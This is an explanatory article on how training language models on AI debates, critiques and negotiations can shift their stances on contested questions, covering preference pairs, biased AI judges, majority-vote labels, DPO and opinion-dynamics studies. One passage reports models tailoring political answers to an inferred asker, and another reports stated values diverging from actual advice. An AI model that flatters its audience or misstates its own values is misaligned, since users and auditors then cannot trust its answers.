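# Unintended value drift in language models trained on AI debates, critiques and compromises

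## What value drift is and where it can enter the training pipeline

Value drift is a change during training in the positions a language model expresses on questions where people's values differ. Developers intend some of this change, and the rest is a side effect. Unintended drift has become a practical worry because developers now train models on deliberation data, which is text that models produce by debating a question, criticising and revising drafts, or negotiating a shared position. If the debates or their scoring favour one side, a model trained on them may come to favour it too.

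In one example, four copies of a model debate the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Two start out in favour of immigration, one against, and one undecided. After two rounds, each copy gives a final answer. Another language model, the AI judge, compares an answer that favours immigration with one that opposes it and picks the one in favour. The software stores the question with both answers, marking the judge's pick as chosen and the other as rejected. This record is called a preference pair, and a training set contains thousands of them.

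The parts of this case all exist. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate topics that included illegal immigration. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) built preference pairs from debates by pairing answers that agreed with the majority with answers that did not. Those pairs came from mathematics problems, where majority answers were right 68.0% of the time and minority answers 28.1%, but immigration policy has no answer key for checking whether the majority is right.

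A language model first learns to predict the next word over a huge body of text. After this, it can continue a passage but can't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic method for training it further, which has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

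The reward model usually rests on a simple assumption about choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so our pair raises the score of the pro-immigration answer and lowers its rival's. The pair does not record whether the winner had better evidence, clearer prose or a more welcome conclusion.

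The last of Lambert's steps is preference optimization. In its reinforcement-learning form, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people choose between answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge supplies the reward. Lambert traces the term RLAIF to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. One early attraction of AI feedback was that it was cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human one $0.67.

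### A value as a distribution of stances

To find out whether a model's values moved, one needs something to measure. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure stances. For a topic $T$ they put many questions $x$ to the model, collect its answers $y$, and estimate for each answer the probability that it supports the topic, stays neutral or opposes it. The model's value on the topic is the average of those probabilities:

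$$v_\theta(T)_s = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(s \mid x_i, y_{ij}, T)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $s$ the stance, $N$ the number of questions on the topic, $K$ the number of answers drawn to each, and $y_{ij}$ the model's $j$-th answer to question $x_i$. The values for support, neutral and oppose add up to one and form the stance distribution. Bhatia and colleagues used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drew five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. The stance is toward the topic, not the wording of the question, so "no, keep the gates open" counts as support for immigration.

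Drift is then a subtraction. Developers save copies of a model as training goes on, and each copy is a checkpoint. For checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, the drift in stance $s$ is

$$M_{s}(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

If support for immigration goes from 0.40 to 0.52, the drift in support is +0.12, and the other two stances must have fallen by a combined 0.12.

The classifier is itself a language model, which is a slight concern. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. Drift is also measured as the difference between two checkpoints, so if the classifier counts a few too many answers as supportive, the error cancels out as long as it is the same size at both.

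A stance is only a proxy for a value. Two answers may support immigration, one because it fills jobs and the other because of a duty to refugees, and both count the same. "Neutral" covers both a careful survey of each side and a refusal to engage. Stances also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 partisan survey items. When the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70–77% of items. Adding one opening sentence that identified the asker as a conservative Republican lowered that share to 14–43%, while identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. An apparent drift between checkpoints could therefore come from a change in how much the model accommodates its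 audience, while its answers to everyone else stay much the same.

A model's stated values can also differ from its conduct. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and compared their answers with the choices they made in 3,000 advice scenarios built from Reddit posts. The correlation was only 0.32, versus 0.41 for the human participants. So a model's stated values might drift while its advice stays the same, or the reverse. Both studies bear on how values are measured, but neither followed a model through training, so they don't show how often measurements of drift are misleading in these ways.

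### Drift and its look-alikes

Comparing a model's stances before and after a single training run cannot show that the data shifted them, because training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples or the sampling of answers. Directional value drift is a change in the stance distribution that goes in the same direction across runs. Suppose a model starts at 40% support, 40% neutral and 20% oppose on immigration, and a developer repeats the same training five times. The following invented figures show four possible outcomes.

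| What happened | Support after each of five runs (%) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional drift | 51, 54, 49, 53, 53 | +12 |
| Random variation | 46, 35, 42, 37, 40 | 0 |
| Loss of variety | 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Intended change | 28, 27, 29, 28, 28 | −12 |

A developer who had made only the first run in the random row would have seen a six-point rise and might have looked for a cause. Even five runs could all change in the same direction by chance, as five coin flips all land the same way one time in sixteen, so the size of the changes relative to their scatter matters as well as their sign.

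In the variety row, two models end with only supporting answers, two with only neutral ones and one with only opposing ones. The average over the five is still the starting 40/40/20, although each model now gives only one kind of answer. If all five had ended with only supporting answers, the average would also have shifted, and the developer would have both problems.

An intended drop in how often a model takes sides looks just like directional drift. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that the model should take sides less often, and the neutral share rose from 40% to 70%. Only that prior decision distinguishes the change from drift, and it may not cover everything that changed. If support fell to 28% and opposition to 2%, supporting answers would outnumber opposing ones by fourteen to one, up from two to one, and that shift would be drift because the developer asked only for neutrality.

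### Four places where a tilt can enter

The discussion or the label could have introduced a slant into the immigration pair, and the training step or repeating the whole process could then have amplified it.

The judge can choose only among the answers the discussion produces. If all four copies finish in favour of immigration, even a fair judge has no opposing answer to choose. Copies of one model also share a default opinion, the position the model takes with no persona and no discussion partner, so the answers may lean one way before the debate begins. It is less clear how much the debate adds to that lean. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, and members' last choice of option matched their first in 92–97% of comparisons. Expressed agreement varied far more. When models were told to be friendly,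 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement, against 10–19% when they were told to be hostile. The stable choices are evidence against the idea that debate readily changes models' opinions. But Qian did not train models on the transcripts, so the evidence covers only the discussion, and the few switches may still have gone the same way. Training would also use the text of the replies, which did change with the instructions.

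Value drift can enter when a judge labels which answer in each pair is better. If the judge slightly prefers pro-immigration answers over others of equal quality, a balanced set of candidate answers will become a set of pairs that favors pro-immigration answers. Reward models can have the same kind of preference. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open-source reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher on average than the right-leaning statements paired with them.

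In controlled experiments, Bhatia and colleagues found that how much a pair changes a model's behaviour during training depends largely on the algorithm and on the value gap, the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected answers. Our pair has a wide gap, but there would be none if both answers were pro-immigration and differed only in style.

The process repeats when the trained model debates the next batch of questions. A shift of three points per round would add up to fifteen points after five rounds if nothing counteracted it. The shift might also fade, or occur alongside model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and variety.

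Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, surveys how developers build such data and similarly separates writing candidate answers, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a training signal. Song treats these stages as interacting, which is a good reason to be cautious about studies of a single stage. For example, a biased judge cannot favor one stance over another when both answers in a pair take the same stance, and a biased set of pairs may barely change a model if the training penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

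### Why more AI labels do not cancel the bias

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Noise is the part of a label that would change on another try or with another rater. Bias is the error that remains once the noise has averaged out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats AI labels as biased wherever the probability that the AI judge prefers the first of two answers, $\tilde g$, differs from the probability that a human evaluator does, $g$.

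Suppose people would split evenly between two equally good answers on immigration, while the judge prefers the supportive one 60% of the time. In 100 labels on such pairs, the supportive answer will usually win between 50 and 70 times, which could almost pass for an even split. In 10,000 labels its share will usually lie between 59% and 61%. The extra labels have given a very precise estimate of the wrong number. For an average of $n$ independent labels, the expected squared error is

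$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single label. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested its three AI judges on a single control text that the researchers themselves had assessed as balanced. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the judges' scores averaged 15.5 with a standard deviation of only 1.6, so they were consistent but off centre. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) provides an older and broader measurement, covering general instructions rather than political ones. A single human's choice differed from the majority of three others 34% of the time, while single AI annotators differed from their own majority less than 20% of the time. Yet the majority verdict of one of the best GPT-4 annotators differed from the human majority in about a third of cases.

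A "low noise" judge can still give inconsistent verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary pairs may well produce fewer flips. On average, eleven repetitions were enough to recover the 50-trial majority with 95% probability, but that majority still includes the judge's bias.

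Bringing in other judges helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, works out how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families, with a correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. Kohli mainly tested logical relations between sentences, so the figure could differ for value questions.

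Adding a few human labels barely changes the average. If 1,000 human labels split evenly and 9,000 judge labels split 60/40, the combined set splits 59/41. Xia and colleagues point out that a small share of human labels does not generally correct the bias. Their remedy starts by measuring the gap between human and judge labels on pairs that have both.

The human half of Lambert's rule also needs qualification. Individual noise does seem to cancel out in many tasks. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with single annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three 68.6% of the time. But human labels are not always noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators gave almost identical ratings, with an average correlation of 0.97. The bias of human labels is also low partly by definition. *AlpacaFarm* sets it at zero because it measures bias against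 the human majority. If most raters shared one view of immigration, they would pass that view on to the model, and this measure would show no bias in their labels.

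## How debates are turned into preference data

Several copies of a model discussing a problem often answer it better than one copy alone, but running them all for every user's question is slow and expensive. Developers would rather run the debates only during training, to get a single model that answers about as well as the group. This requires a rule for sorting the text of a debate into writing to imitate and writing to avoid. The usual rules work well on maths problems, but on contested questions they can treat an answer as good just because it matches the group's opinion.

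### Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment

The simplest rule is to trust the majority. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues use it in a method they call Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Their main setup has three copies of one small model and two rounds:

1. Each copy answers the problem alone and writes out its reasoning.
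2. Each copy reads the other two answers and writes a revised one.
3. A program extracts the final answer from each revised text and takes the most common one as the group's answer.
4. The program marks the revised texts that reach the group's answer as preferred and the others as dispreferred.
5. Training uses the sorted texts, and the updated copies can then debate new problems.

Nobody checks whether the group's answer is correct. In one published transcript, the question is how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons over 100 miles. One copy of the model correctly worked out 300 miles, but the other two settled on 48, which became the group's answer. The sorting rule therefore puts the correct solution among the texts the model is trained to avoid.

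Samanta and colleagues compared four ways of training on the sorted texts. SFT imitates the preferred texts and ignores the rest. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several new answers to a problem, and each earns a reward if it matches the group's answer from the debate. Training then favours the answers that beat the average of their batch. KTO, a relative of DPO, uses single texts marked good or bad. DPO pairs each preferred text with each dispreferred text from the same debate and minimises

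$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which includes the other copies' earlier answers. $y^+$ is a majority text and $y^-$ is a minority text. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off. Unanimous debates produce no pairs. In an analysis of 742 problems, 70.5% gave a usable signal.

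The gains were large for some models. After DPO, Llama-8B's accuracy when answering alone rose from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH (high-school competition problems) and from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems). SFT barely changed its MATH score and lowered its GSM8K score to 42.1%. When three copies debated, the accuracy of their majority answer on MATH rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. Phi-4B, however, stayed at 34.6% on MATH after DPO. A limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer lowered the starting scores, but for each gain they split by cause, Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69% to better reasoning.

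Labels based on the debate's majority answer often worked about as well as labels based on the correct answer. After DPO, Llama-8B scored 77.7% on GSM8K with majority labels and 76.3% with correct-answer labels. This is probably because majority answers were forty points more accurate than minority answers.

During training, the reward for preferred texts stayed roughly the same or rose slightly, while the reward for dispreferred texts fell sharply. Samanta and colleagues conclude that training "primarily discourages generation of minority or outlier outputs", which in arithmetic are mostly mistakes.

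### What other methods keep from a debate

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a simpler predecessor of MACA, also used the last round's majority to choose the answers, but only trained models to imitate them. Other methods use different parts of the debate. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) had a small student model debate three larger teacher models. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) had models criticise each other's reasoning and then trained one model on the outcome. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to reproduce the reasoning of five debaters, including their corrections.

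| Method | Kept | Discarded | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACA | Full text of the last round, with earlier answers as context | Unanimous debates, under DPO | The majority of the copies |
| Zhou and colleagues | Right and wrong answers to the same prompt, with critiques as context | For the pairs, rounds without both a right and a wrong answer | An answer key |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The group's answer and a shortened rationale | The turns of the debate and many steps that only one agent gave | Consensus, or a majority vote if there is none |
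| Luo and colleagues | Reasoning that reaches the right answer, especially after a correction | Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer | An answer key, plus a model that scores each step |

In Zhou and colleagues' preference tree, the root is a prompt containing the problem and everything from the previous round: the answers, the reflections of agents that answered incorrectly, and the feedback from agents that answered correctly. One correct and one incorrect reply branch off from the root and form a preference pair. The student's average accuracy on three science subjects and MATH rose from 24.0% to 38.2%, although SFT on correct answers alone had already raised it to 36.0%. The reflections and feedback mattered more when the student could reconsider its answers. On physics, it then scored 36.9%, against 31.4% for a version trained without them.

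Srivastava and colleagues discard much more, keeping only steps from the highest-scoring agent's rationale that at least two agents gave or that add a new symbolic manipulation. The GRPO reward is then 2 points for matching the group's answer, half a point for correct formatting and up to half a point for brevity. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0% to 55.9%, compared with 51.3% under DPO and 47.3% under SFT. MACA usually did better with DPO or KTO than with GRPO, so the best way to train on debates seems to depend on the setup. One model's score fell by 2.4 percentage points on the easier GSM8K, and the researchers found too many shortcuts in its training texts. This was an unintended change passed on through debate data, but in problem-solving habits rather than values.

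In AgentArk, the group still has some influence despite the answer key, because Luo and colleagues' step-scoring model gives higher scores to steps that fit the debaters' consensus. Single models improved by 4.8% on average.

The studies tested all four methods on reasoning and knowledge, and none compared the model's stances on contested questions before and after training. Luo and colleagues did use TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but those questions have accepted answers. Zhou and colleagues list the restriction to knowledge and reasoning as a limitation, and Samanta and colleagues mention that their method could amplify existing biases. The experiments are unusual in following debate data into a trained model, but they only measure accuracy and related skills, so they would not have detected a change in a model's position on immigration, for example.

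### The same recipe on a contested question

Suppose three copies of a model debate whether to stop immigration. Copy A is against stopping it because hospitals and farms need workers. Copy B is also against, because the country has a duty to refugees. Copy C is in favour of stopping it because new arrivals push up rents in towns that build few homes. In the second round, A concedes the point about rents, but no copy changes sides.

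The program extracts "no", "no" and "yes". "No" becomes the group's answer, and DPO receives two pairs, A over C and B over C. The format is the same as for the fuel-tank problem, where the label was a guess about a fact and could be wrong, but this label records only that two of the three copies favored the same answer. C is the negative example in both pairs even if it made no factual error and wrote the most careful text of the three.

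Before training, the two ratios in the DPO formula are both 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of A's text by 1 and lowers that of C's text by 4, the bracket becomes 5 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of A's text had risen by 5 and that of C's had not changed, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. In MACA's runs, most of the difference came from lowering the log-probability of the minority text. If the same happened in debates about values, the model would mainly learn not to write answers like C's. It might become less likely to give C's argument about rents as well as C's conclusion, although training on A's concession would slightly counter this.

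A single copy's answer can decide the direction of training. If B had given more weight to rents than to refugees, the label would have flipped and A would have been the negative example. With a neutral option, the copies could also split three ways, in which case MACA picks a winner at random. These chance outcomes would average out over thousands of debates if the model leaned neither way, but there is some reason to doubt that it would. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, agents playing Republicans moved toward neutral positions, while agents playing Democrats or neutral parties mostly kept theirs.

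Debate, Reflect, and Distill and AgentArk both require an answer key, so to use either on this question, someone would have to write one or treat the majority answer as correct. With the majority answer as the key, AgentArk's preference for corrected reasoning would favour texts in which a copy first supports stopping immigration and is then persuaded to change its mind. DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE needs no answer key and could run unchanged, but its shortening rule would remove the reasons about workers and refugees, because only A mentions workers and only B mentions refugees. It would keep the point about rents, which both A and C mention, so the model would learn to answer "no" with a rationale that supports "yes".

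### How a majority label enlarges a lean

If three copies answer the immigration question independently, each saying "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time, the majority answer is "no" in 64.8% of debates. SFT on the majority's texts would use a training set in which 66% of texts have the answer "no", because the majority rule removes dissenting texts.

DPO looks safer at first. It skips unanimous debates, and among the rest the majority is "no" exactly 60% of the time, which matches the model's existing lean. But DPO treats that 60% as evidence that "no" is the better answer, and adds the preference to the lean the model already has. If we count all texts with the same conclusion as one answer, the odds at the exact minimum of the loss are

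$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{no})}{\pi_\theta(\text{yes})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in MACA's main experiments, the odds are about 86 to 1, so the model would answer "no" almost 99% of the time. This is a limit rather than a forecast, because training normally stops well before the minimum and copies that are shown each other's answers are not independent. Still, the model started at 60%, and no step in the calculation involved a reason to prefer "no".

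For reinforcement learning, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives a similar result. A model draws three independent answers to a two-option question and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. If it gives one option with probability $p$, the average push toward that option is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

On each question, training pushes the model toward whichever answer is already ahead. If the answers are evenly split, there is no push in either direction.

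The pushes from different questions may not cancel, even if some lean one way and some the other, because the questions share the model's parameters. A parameter that shifts all answers in the same direction accumulates the training signal from every question, so it receives more than a parameter specific to one question. In Ding's model, a small common shift grows while the questions are still undecided ($p$ between roughly 21% and 79%). In a small trained network, removing the shared direction prevented a collapse into one answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ding did not study debates or values, so it is an open question whether a general political lean would behave like this shared direction.

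Experiments on larger models show that the feedback can seriously harm performance. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority labels improved at first and then deteriorated quickly. Masking the wrong labels stabilised its performance. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse. MACA's models, however, mostly held or slightly extended their gains over three rounds of debate and training, so collapse isn't inevitable. Masking worked because the wrong labels were known, and no list of wrong labels exists for the immigration question.

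A developer can avoid the majority label by stating what a good outcome is. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) did this with 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Two copies of a model took on opposed personas and negotiated for up to seven turns. An AI judge then scored the agreed solution from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored zero, so the training also discouraged holding out, whatever the reason.

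Here the developers at least chose the direction, and they checked whether the model moved that way. The model matched one trained on the same objective without negotiation, and it resolved conflicts much better. They tested the chosen objective, conflict resolution and general language skills, but not the distribution of the model's stances on other topics. They also switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which removed one restraint on side effects that their tests were not designed to find.

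## Why debating models slide toward a default opinion

A majority label enlarges whatever lean a group of copies has, so it matters how debate changes that lean before the vote. Suppose a model's default opinion on immigration is mildly favourable. A debate might leave the copies' opinions unchanged, bring them together midway between their opening positions, or move them toward the default. Only the last of these would shift opinions in the same direction across thousands of debates.

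Researchers have seen all of these outcomes, depending on the model and the set-up. Most of the studies are by researchers who simulate public opinion with language models, and they cover only the discussion. Two groups trained models to test whether a new default opinion would redirect later conversations, but they used interview answers and chat messages rather than debate transcripts.

### Partisans who drift back

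Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had language models play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, four topics that were especially divisive among Americans in a 2023 survey. The model first wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. Each story became the prompt for one agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions. Another agent received only the sentence "You are an American", so its answers indicated the model's default opinion.

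The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated from 0 to 10 how serious the problem was. The software kept these ratings out of the conversation, so no agent could react to them. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the results.

The default agent hardly moved, and the partisan agents moved toward it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default was close to the Democratic position, so the Republican agents moved the most. On illegal immigration, the default favoured neither party, and both sides moved toward the middle. Most of the change came in the first round. These results are for GPT-3.5, but two smaller open models behaved similarly.

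The partisans moved toward the default even when the default agent was absent, so they weren't simply giving in to it. Compromise between opponents doesn't explain the movement either, because Republicans paired with other Republicans also became more moderate on average. If they had merely split their differences, their average would have stayed the same. Pairs of Democrats also moved toward the default. By contrast, a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England found that discussion among like-minded people made them more polarised.

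It is less clear that the agents persuaded each other. All the comparisons are between debates, so some of the movement may come from agents drifting out of their personas as the conversation grows longer.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the role of the default opinion by changing it. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then used SFT to train the open model Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. In debates about racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 when training could adjust few parameters and to 1.9 when it could adjust many. Adding DPO, with Republican answers as chosen and Democratic ones as rejected, lowered the rating to 0.4. When the researchers reran debates with the original personas on retrained models, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers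 had the opposite effect.

So a model's own writing can shift its default opinion, and the new default can shift later debates. The DPO version lost only two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks could easily have missed the change. But all the preferred answers came from one party, by design. A debate transcript contains more than one side, so training on it would probably have a smaller effect.

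### Separating persuasion from bias

An agent's stated opinion might change because of its partner's arguments, but also because the model has a default opinion on the topic, tends to agree with any statement, or defers to whoever spoke first. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) estimates the size of each effect.

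They had two agents discuss one of twelve statements for five rounds. The statements ranged from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent began with an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement), and the researchers measured its opinion again after every round. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of topic and starting opinions on each of six models. The expected change in agent $i$'s opinion after a round with agent $j$ is

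$$\Delta x_i = w_{\text{int}}(x_j - x_i) + w_{\text{topic}}(b - x_i) + w_{\text{agree}}(2 - x_i) + w_{\text{anchor}}(x_1(0) - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two opinions before the round, and each $w$ is the weight of one term. The interaction term draws an agent toward its partner's opinion. The topic term draws it toward $b$, the model's attractor for that topic, and the agreement term always draws it toward +2. The anchoring term applies only to the second speaker and draws it toward $x_1(0)$, the first speaker's opening opinion. Each weight decays exponentially over the rounds, and the actual shifts vary randomly around the expected shift.

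Brockers and colleagues fitted the weights by Bayesian inference, which starts from broad guesses and narrows them to the values that best account for the data. To distinguish a default opinion from an agreement bias, they also asked about each statement in negated form. An agent with a default opinion reverses its answer when the statement is negated, while an agent with a pure agreement bias says yes to both versions.

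An invented example shows which terms can cause drift. Two agents start at +1 and −1 on the statement "Immigration benefits the country". The attractor is +1.5, the interaction weight is 0.2, the topic weight is 0.3 and the other two weights are zero. The first agent shifts by 0.2 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the second by 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 = +1.15, so they finish the round at 0.75 and 0.15. Interaction moved each agent 0.4 toward the other, which didn't change their average. The topic bias caused the whole rise in the average, from 0 to 0.45. In this equation, persuasion can bring agents closer to agreement, but it can't cause drift as long as both respond equally strongly to each other.

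In all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the fitted data than any other single effect. The attractors mostly lay near the opinions the models gave without an assigned stance. They were close to the ends of the scale on questions with a scientific consensus and nearer the middle on matters of taste. Interaction came second in most models. Its effect tended to exceed that of topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these models changed their opinions least, so the result partly reflects a weak topic bias rather than strong persuasion. Agreement bias was about as strong as the other two effects in Llama 3.1 8B, negative in Qwen2.5 7B and about zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Anchoring predicted very little in any model.

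The equation assumes that each pull grows in proportion to distance and that the pulls add up. Under those assumptions, training also moved the attractor. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of the open model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each of five opinion levels. The attractors then followed the agents' assigned opinions more closely than they had with prompts alone, even at strong disagreement.

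Larger groups show a similar pull. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. They started from classical equations in which people average their neighbours' views, stick to their opening view or listen mainly to those who agree with them. Adding a pull toward a single opinion, the same for every agent, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, while accounting for sticking to opening views and selective listening barely improved the predictions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, also found that agents typically reach a consensus that differs from the one predicted by averaging over the network.

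The fitted pull can be strong enough to overturn a unanimous start. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, Probine and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.2891 on a shared opinion of +0.8513, on a scale from −1 to +1, and a weight of 0.0383 on each agent's opening view. Taken at face value, these weights imply that a network in which every agent began fully opposed, at −1, would settle at

$$\frac{0.0383 \times (-1) + 0.2891 \times 0.8513}{0.0383 + 0.2891} \approx 0.63$$

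That reading is probably too literal. Probine and colleagues note that the shared opinion may also reflect the prompts, the models' habitual wording and the method of scoring posts.

### Agreement drift

An agreement bias matters for deliberation data because the wording of the debate question can then influence which opinion the models favour. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. After hearing a neighbour's argument, an agent moved one step towards the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the argument, one step away if it rejected it, and not at all if it ignored it.

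When half the agents started at each extreme, populations of Llama 3.2 3B shifted toward agreement in every network that let the two camps mix. When only 10 of the 100 agents began in agreement and the network linked opposite camps, agreement still became the most common view. Populations of Gemma 3 4B kept almost exactly their starting split. They moved toward agreement only when the researchers told agents what their neighbours thought, and then mainly in well-mixed networks.

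Every run used the statement that the ship is the same, so the results could reflect either a tendency to agree or a default opinion about ships. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) tested both this statement and the opposite one, that the ship is different. Mistral agents drifted toward agreement with both, which points to an agreement bias. Llama agents' behaviour changed markedly with the wording.

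A model like Mistral would tend to agree with both "We should stop immigration" and "We should let immigration continue", so the two wordings would push the debates in opposite political directions. A developer could cancel much of this effect by using both wordings equally often. A default opinion in favour of immigration would remain, because it pushes the debates in the same direction under either wording.

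### How a small lean becomes a consensus

Conformity can move a group of agents well past its default opinion, so that a barely noticeable lean becomes near unanimity, whereas a pull toward the default can move the group only as far as the default itself. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains this effect of conformity with a model physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

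Each agent chooses +1 or −1, say for or against more immigration. If $m$ is the average choice, the share in favour is $(1+m)/2$. The pull on each agent toward +1 is $u = Jm + h$, where $J$ measures its conformity to the group and $h$ its own lean. The agent chooses +1 with probability

$$P(+1) = \frac{e^{\beta u}}{e^{\beta u} + e^{-\beta u}}$$

A small $\beta$ makes the choice nearly random and a large one makes it nearly certain. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) The expected choice is $P(+1) - P(-1)$, which equals $\tanh(\beta u)$. In a large group the average choice comes very close to the expected one, so from one round to the next

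$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\beta\left(J\,m(t) + h\right)\right]$$

With a small lean, $h = 0.05$, and conformity of $J = 1$, the average settles at about $m = 0.05$ when $\beta = 0.5$, a majority of 52.5%. When $\beta = 1.5$, it settles at about $m = 0.89$, a majority of 94%. Agents that ignored each other would have produced majorities of only 51% and 54%. If the agents started evenly split at $\beta = 1.5$, the share in favour would be 54%, 59%, 67%, 76%, 85% and 90% after each of the first six rounds.

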